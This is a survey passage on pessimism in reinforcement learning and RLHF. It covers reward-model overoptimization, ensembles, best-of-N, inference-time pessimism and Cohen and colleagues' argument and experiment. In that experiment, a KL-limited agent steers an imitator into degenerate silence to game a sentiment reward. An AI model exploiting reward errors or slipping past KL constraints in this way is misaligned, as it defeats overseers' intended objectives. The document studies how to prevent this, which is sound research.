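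A Bayesian agent needs only a roughly correct prior here. If q is the probability that the world is risky, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10q per pull, which falls below 0.3 once q exceeds 4 percent. Any prior clearly above that level leads to caution from the start. Pessimism is useful when the designer can't tell whether the true probability is above or below 4 percent, but it incurs a regret of about 40 in worlds that turn out to be safe.

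In a second experiment, Aryal and colleagues let the success rates change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst-case agent always picks the second arm, even if the first keeps yielding more reward. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme combination of rates. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. In both experiments, the problem had no changing states, and the agent's hypotheses included the trap from the start.

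### Policies that go on learning after deployment

NEUBAY's policy adapts through its memory, while its network stays fixed after training. Offline-to-online learning trains a policy on a dataset, deploys it, and keeps updating the network with new experience. A pessimistic start can then hinder learning, because the agent avoids the unfamiliar actions whose results would correct its estimates.

Low estimates can also make a good policy worse. Suppose that the pretrained policy's usual action is worth 60 but has a pessimistic estimate of 20. During deployment, the agent tries an action worth 30 and revises that action's estimate to 30. Because this estimate is now the higher of the two, the agent switches to the worse action until further experience raises the usual action's estimate.

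Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, summarise several earlier remedies. Cal-QL (2023) keeps the pessimistic values above the value of a reference policy. In the example, a reference policy worth 50 would keep the estimate for the usual action from falling to 20, so the inferior action would not overtake it. RLPD (2023) trains an online agent on equal amounts of old and new data, without a pessimistic stage. WSRL (2025) recalibrates the pretrained value function on new data before normal training resumes. OPT (2025) trains a second value function and gradually changes the weight given to each.

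Li, Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. They pretrain the policy by imitation alone. Just before deployment, they train a new value function on the recorded data in a warm-up that takes 0.5 percent of all training steps, and then continue training online. On a simulated puzzle task, one algorithm succeeded about 70 percent of the time with this method and less than 40 percent when it kept its old value function. The method also clearly helped on a task with three cubes, where the old value estimates stayed low while the new ones rose quickly. On three other manipulation tasks, most versions did about as well either way.

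The algorithms in these tests had no explicit penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the algorithms' value functions were too low because failed and mediocre attempts dominated the data. If so, removing the penalty doesn't guarantee a neutral starting point. The researchers' most direct evidence that an inherited value function stays wrong comes from a 4 × 4 grid with a deliberately misleading dataset.

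### Keeping several levels of pessimism

The best initial level of pessimism may depend on what the agent encounters later. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies that put different weights on predicted reward and on staying where the model is certain. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task after deployment was the same as in the data, but the most optimistic policy did best when the researchers changed the physics and the rewards. The same reversal occurred in four other settings.

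The HiP3 method keeps a pool of such policies, ranks them in trial runs after deployment, and retains the best few. At every step, a selection rule chooses which policy acts based on the current state, favouring policies that have earned high rewards in similar states and those that have been tried little. Only the chosen policy is updated.

The table compares the average results of three methods across the three simulated robots after 100,000 steps of online learning. MBPO uses a learned world model but starts without offline data. The researchers altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards to create the changed tasks.

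| Method | Same task, random data | Same task, medium-expert data | Changed tasks, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 9.9 | 104.8 | 44.3 |
| MBPO, from scratch | 71.9 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| HiP3 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 77.3 |

With random data, an agent trained from scratch did far better than Cal-QL with its pretrained policy. Part of this difference may come from MBPO's world model, which Cal-QL lacks and which lets an agent learn more from each real step. With medium-expert data, Cal-QL did better than both this agent and HiP3. Pessimistic pretraining is therefore worth keeping when the dataset contains expert behaviour and the task stays the same. The guarantees for fixed datasets are also strongest in this case.

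HiP3's performance still drops at the beginning of online learning, which matters for safety, and the paper leaves this to future work. The trial runs used to rank the policies are a further risk. Ranking the policies from recorded data instead lowered the average on four changed tasks only slightly, from 82.1 to 78.4.

These results are consistent with Sentenac and colleagues' advice to be pessimistic in short deployments and optimistic in long ones, but how far the new task departs from the old data also matters. A designer often won't know this in advance. HiP3 learns it by acting, so it can't help when the first wrong action does the harm.

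### Physical robots

NEUBAY, PSPO, critic-free pretraining and HiP3 were all tested in simulation, and HiP3's changed tasks use the same simulators with different settings. Evidence from physical machines is scarce, but Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) report in *Offline Robotic World Model* (also titled *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*) that a walking policy trained entirely on recorded data, inside a learned world model, worked on a physical robot. To their knowledge, this was the first such demonstration.

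One method keeps MOPO's penalty and computes the uncertainty estimate u as the variance among the predictions of five heads that share one recurrent network. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot controlled 50 times a second, this variance grew along with the model's actual error as the model predicted further ahead.

They then varied the penalty weight λ, using data from an expert policy that follows speed commands. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed outside it, where the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk at all. With λ at 2 or above, policies were overcautious and stayed too close to familiar states. Policies performed best with λ between these values.

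This agrees with the simulated results for narrow data, where NEUBAY was weakest and a moderate penalty doubled its score on one hopper dataset. The values of λ aren't comparable, because Ni and colleagues rescale the disagreement and Li, Krause and Hutter don't. The robot experiment also doesn't test whether long rollouts, a hundred models and a policy with memory could replace the penalty on a real machine. The comparison of penalties covers one robot and one kind of task, and a short test of following speed commands can't show how often the robot would fall in months of use.

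## Experiments with learned rewards and language models

In the robot benchmarks, the simulator supplied the reward, and the main uncertainty was how the robot would move. With a language model, the conversation after each answer is known exactly, but no simulator can measure how good the answer is. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, and they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

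In its simplest form, RLHF is a contextual bandit with a fixed dataset of comparisons. The prompt is the state, a whole answer is the action, and the episode ends there. Most reward models are trained on the assumption that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the reward. Under this formula, people prefer answer a 73 percent of the time if its reward is one point higher, and 95 percent of the time if it is three points higher.

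### How training finds overrated answers

In best-of-N sampling, developers leave the language model unchanged, draw N answers to a prompt and return the one that the reward model scores highest. They can also train the language model by reinforcement learning and penalise it for moving away from its starting policy π₀, called the base policy. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀. PSPO uses the same kind of penalty, and in both cases the best policy weights each starting probability by an exponential, here exp(r̂/τ), where r̂ is the answer's estimated reward.

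An error in r̂ therefore has an exponential effect. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, training multiplies that answer's probability by an extra factor of about 7 at τ = 1 and 3,000 at τ = 0.25, compared with an answer it rates correctly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the resulting loss of true reward, which depends on the error through this exponential. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the learned score usually keeps rising as training continues, while true quality improves for a while and then often declines.

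### Pessimistic estimates from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are linear in known features of the prompt and answer. They prove that choosing the answer with the highest reward under the best-fitting model can fail even with many comparisons, and give an example where the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one.

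For example, suppose people have compared answers A and B thousands of times, but have compared C with A only once. If C's true reward is one point lower than A's, C still has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, it has no losses in the data, so its best-fitting reward is the highest the model allows, and the agent picks C.

The pessimistic version keeps every set of parameters that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the set that gives it the lowest value. If the comparisons cover the best policy, the pessimistic version's loss shrinks as √(d/n) with high probability. Coverage means something slightly different here, because a comparison gives information only about the difference between two answers. Thousands of comparisons among polite answers don't show whether a blunt one would be better. The theory treats the features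 as fixed, although developers often train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers could add pessimism through regularisation or existing offline methods such as CQL.

### The lowest of several scores

Coste and colleagues tried a simpler approach with an ensemble of five reward models. They compared using the average score with two pessimistic rules, using the lowest score and using the average minus λ times the variance. In this illustration, four of the five models overrate a flashy answer, and λ is 0.5, which worked best in their tests.

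| Rule | Flashy answer, scores 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | Plain answer, five scores of 1.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 | flashy |
| Lowest | −2.0 | 1.5 | plain |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.0 | 1.5 | plain |

The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training comparisons and scored the final answers in place of human judges. In some tests, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

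With best-of-N sampling at up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved final performance over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. All three rules achieved similar gains, so combining several models, rather than pessimism, produced much of the benefit. With noisy labels and large N, quality declined under the plain average but not under the two pessimistic rules.

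In reinforcement learning, neither pessimistic rule fully prevented the decline by itself, but both did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. It replaces the reward with

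−τ · log E[ exp(−r/τ) ],

where the expectation runs over the possible rewards of an answer. As τ grows, this approaches the average, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. For the flashy answer it gives 1.78 at τ = 10, −0.42 at τ = 1 and −1.84 at τ = 0.1. Since τ is also the strength of the KL penalty, the formula recommends more pessimism when the language model is freer to move.

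*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Two months after Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion using human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, they pretrained five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet more than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different answers out of 16, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies.

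Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and that both worked better than a single model. Coste and colleagues had used the weaker kind, in which all members start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using an ensemble's lowest score worked less well than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

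Taking the lowest score also has a technical weakness. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so each model's scores for a prompt can include a different constant offset. If one model's scores are all far below the others', that model alone determines the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

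Even the best ensembles did not eliminate the problem. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. All members of the ensemble scored these outputs highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for averages. As the number n of independently trained reward models grows, the result of training on their average reward approaches that of training on their expected reward, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal if the expected reward is right, but if that reward is biased, it approaches the policy that is best for the biased reward.

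Taking the minimum helps only a little more. Suppose every model scores long answers 2 points too high and also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The lowest of five scores is still about 1.65 points too high on average, and the lowest of a hundred is about 1.25 points too high.

### Pessimistic choice among sampled answers

The optimizer's curse is easy to see in best-of-N sampling. Suppose a language model answers correctly half the time, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and the reward model scores it above every correct answer. Best-of-N returns such an answer 1 percent of the time at N = 10, 63 percent at N = 1,000 and 99 percent at N = 5,000.

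*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with any level of error. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the base policy. The loss of best-of-N can grow as ε√N. Even the best choice of N can leave a loss of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible algorithm achieves √C · ε, where C is the average, over the best policy's answers, of the ratio of an answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the base policy. If ε = 0.001 and C = 1, the last two losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

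Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gets its lower bound from a short argument. Let C_π be the same average for any policy π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on π's answers is at most ε√C_π. This is at most (b·C_π + ε²/b)/2 for any positive number b, so

true value of π ≥ estimated value − b·C_π/2 − ε²/(2b).

The last term is the same for every policy. Maximising the rest gives

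π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max( 0, (r̂(x,y) − c)/b ),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm estimates c from N sampled answers and then accepts or rejects candidates so that their final probabilities roughly follow this formula. The weight of an answer grows linearly with its score and not exponentially, which limits what a few overrated answers can gain.

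In the example, let the reward model score correct answers at 0.9, the overrated answer at 1 and all others at 0. With b = 0.1, the algorithm returns the overrated answer about 0.3 percent of the time, and drawing more samples does not raise this rate. With b = 0.0001, it returns the overrated answer every time. The designer has to choose b, and the ideal value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

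Huang and colleagues tested the method with N = 8,192 on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and academic questions (MMLU). With the language model Phi-3-Mini, it had higher average accuracy than best-of-N in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 percent compared with the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest, best-of-N gained slightly more, 13.1 percent against 12.4. These results use the best value of b, so they have the same tuning problem as the robot benchmarks.

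Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this method too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike. They return to subtracting a penalty from each score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers, and use its prediction error on a new answer as the penalty. They trained this network only on GSM8K and tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

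| Task | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tasks, it worked best without a reward model, so it acted as a preference for familiar-looking answers rather than a correction to a useful score. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty ranks a long wrong answer lower, but that answer also lacks the required format, so part of the gain may come from formatting. Larger predictor networks matched the reward model's signals more closely but gave slightly worse results because they also predicted unusual answers well.

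Other work tries to improve the uncertainty estimate itself. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares how different designs affect the estimate's quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each reward an interval, adjusts the intervals on held-out data so that they contain the right value at a stated rate, and uses their width during training. Such guarantees apply to answers like the held-out ones, but training moves the language model towards different answers.

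### Staying close to an imitator

The KL penalty is supposed to work even when every reward model is wrong. If a trusted person would almost never do something harmful, an agent that stays close to that person's policy should almost never do it either. In practice, though, the base policy is only a learned imitation of that person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) that this difference can defeat the purpose of the penalty.

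KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a trusted person never takes action X, and an uncertain imitator gives X a probability of 1 percent. The imitator is very accurate, with a divergence from the person to the imitator of only 0.01 nats. If an agent always takes X, the divergence from the agent to the imitator is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, which is within a budget of 5 nats, but the divergence from the agent to the trusted person is infinite.

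The argument for advanced agents has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a Bayesian imitator must give some probability to actions that the person would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out.
2. An agent trained for reward can turn that small probability into a large one.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "search for the plan with the most reward and follow it".
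4. An imitator that favours simple explanations gives simple behaviour more probability than complicated behaviour.

The theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person and halves a model's prior for each extra bit of its program. Let E be an event that has never happened before. For each model, the proof constructs an altered one that behaves identically until E and then switches to a nearly reward-maximising plan. The precedent theorem uses the same device to make an agent cautious, but here it gives the agent more freedom. If the switch adds Δ bits to a program, the altered models together have at least about 2^(−Δ) of the probability when E occurs. The agent can therefore follow the plan from then on with a total penalty of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

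This amount does not depend on how long the agent then acts. With Δ = 100, it is 69 nats. Even a seemingly strict limit of 0.01 nats per word fragment allows 100 nats over 10,000 fragments. The hidden constants could make Δ much larger, and one component of Δ depends on the imitator's probabilities in a way that is hard to interpret.

More training data helps little. As the data grows, new events become harder to describe, but fairly simple ones, such as reaching step one billion, still occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can imitate the person until such an event and save its budget for afterwards.

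Limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence. With a limit of 1 percent, the agent could move 1 percent of its probability to a reward-maximising plan that the person would never follow, even if the imitation were perfect. A finite limit on KL divergence would at least rule out actions to which the imitation gives zero probability.

### A teacher who falls silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. It generated a student's replies and also served as the base policy for a teacher. The teacher earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive in sentiment. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or word fragments.

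The researchers kept Mixtral's weights fixed and trained a single layer of about 390 million weights to adjust its predictions. They enforced a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which was 20 nats in three runs and 10 in four. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward. The seven runs took about 25 days on two graphics processors.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence brings steady, moderate rewards. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base policy itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards.

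GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the unmodified base policy to the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the divergence budget, the average divergence per token fell, but behaviour did not become more normal. Silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

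A policy within 10 nats of another can do every time what the other does only once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student in this way. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them. However, they did not measure this frequency, and Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, which may include transcripts with blank turns.

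The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple, unrepresentative behaviour. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns this reward. An ensemble of sentiment models probably wouldn't have helped, since they could all reasonably rate an empty reply as neutral.

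### A pessimistic base policy

The proposed remedy replaces the averaging imitator with the pessimistic one of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Every policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the person, so any limit on its distance from the imitator also holds for its distance from the person.

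Suppose the plausible models give action X an average probability of 1 percent, but one of them gives it one in a million. A policy that always takes X has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the average and 13.8 nats from the minimum. If one model gives X zero probability, any finite limit on divergence from the minimum prevents the policy from ever taking X.

In some situations every action may exceed the budget, and the agent must then be allowed to ask a person for help. The guarantee also weakens as the budget grows. A budget of 10 nats still allows the agent to do regularly what the person would do once in 22,000 times.

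No experiment has tested this remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues consider an ensemble a possible starting point, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant explanations of the person's behaviour.

### From single answers to agents

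Apart from the silent teacher, these language-model experiments mostly end after one answer. A bad answer lowers a score, but it can't close off later options, change what the raters see or interfere with the record of the reward. The experiments therefore give evidence about how a search exploits errors in a fixed reward model, but little about traps or tampering.

Tests with longer sequences of actions are still small. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards when either the reward model or the human labels are uncertain. It reports 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking in a gridworld, where designers can list the possible hacks in advance, and its other tests use simulated robots. An agent with access to the internet or a company's computers keeps encountering situations that no one has labelled. Cohen and colleagues' theorem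 covers such environments, but only for an imitator that no computer can run exactly.

Shared errors may also be harder to detect when reward models are trained on human preferences. If raters can't tell a working program from one that only looks right, every model trained on their choices can learn the same mistake. The models will then give similar scores, so the penalty for disagreement will be small, and a judge trained on the same choices will rate the faulty programs highly too. GSM8K avoids this problem because its answer key doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but most open-ended tasks have no answer key.
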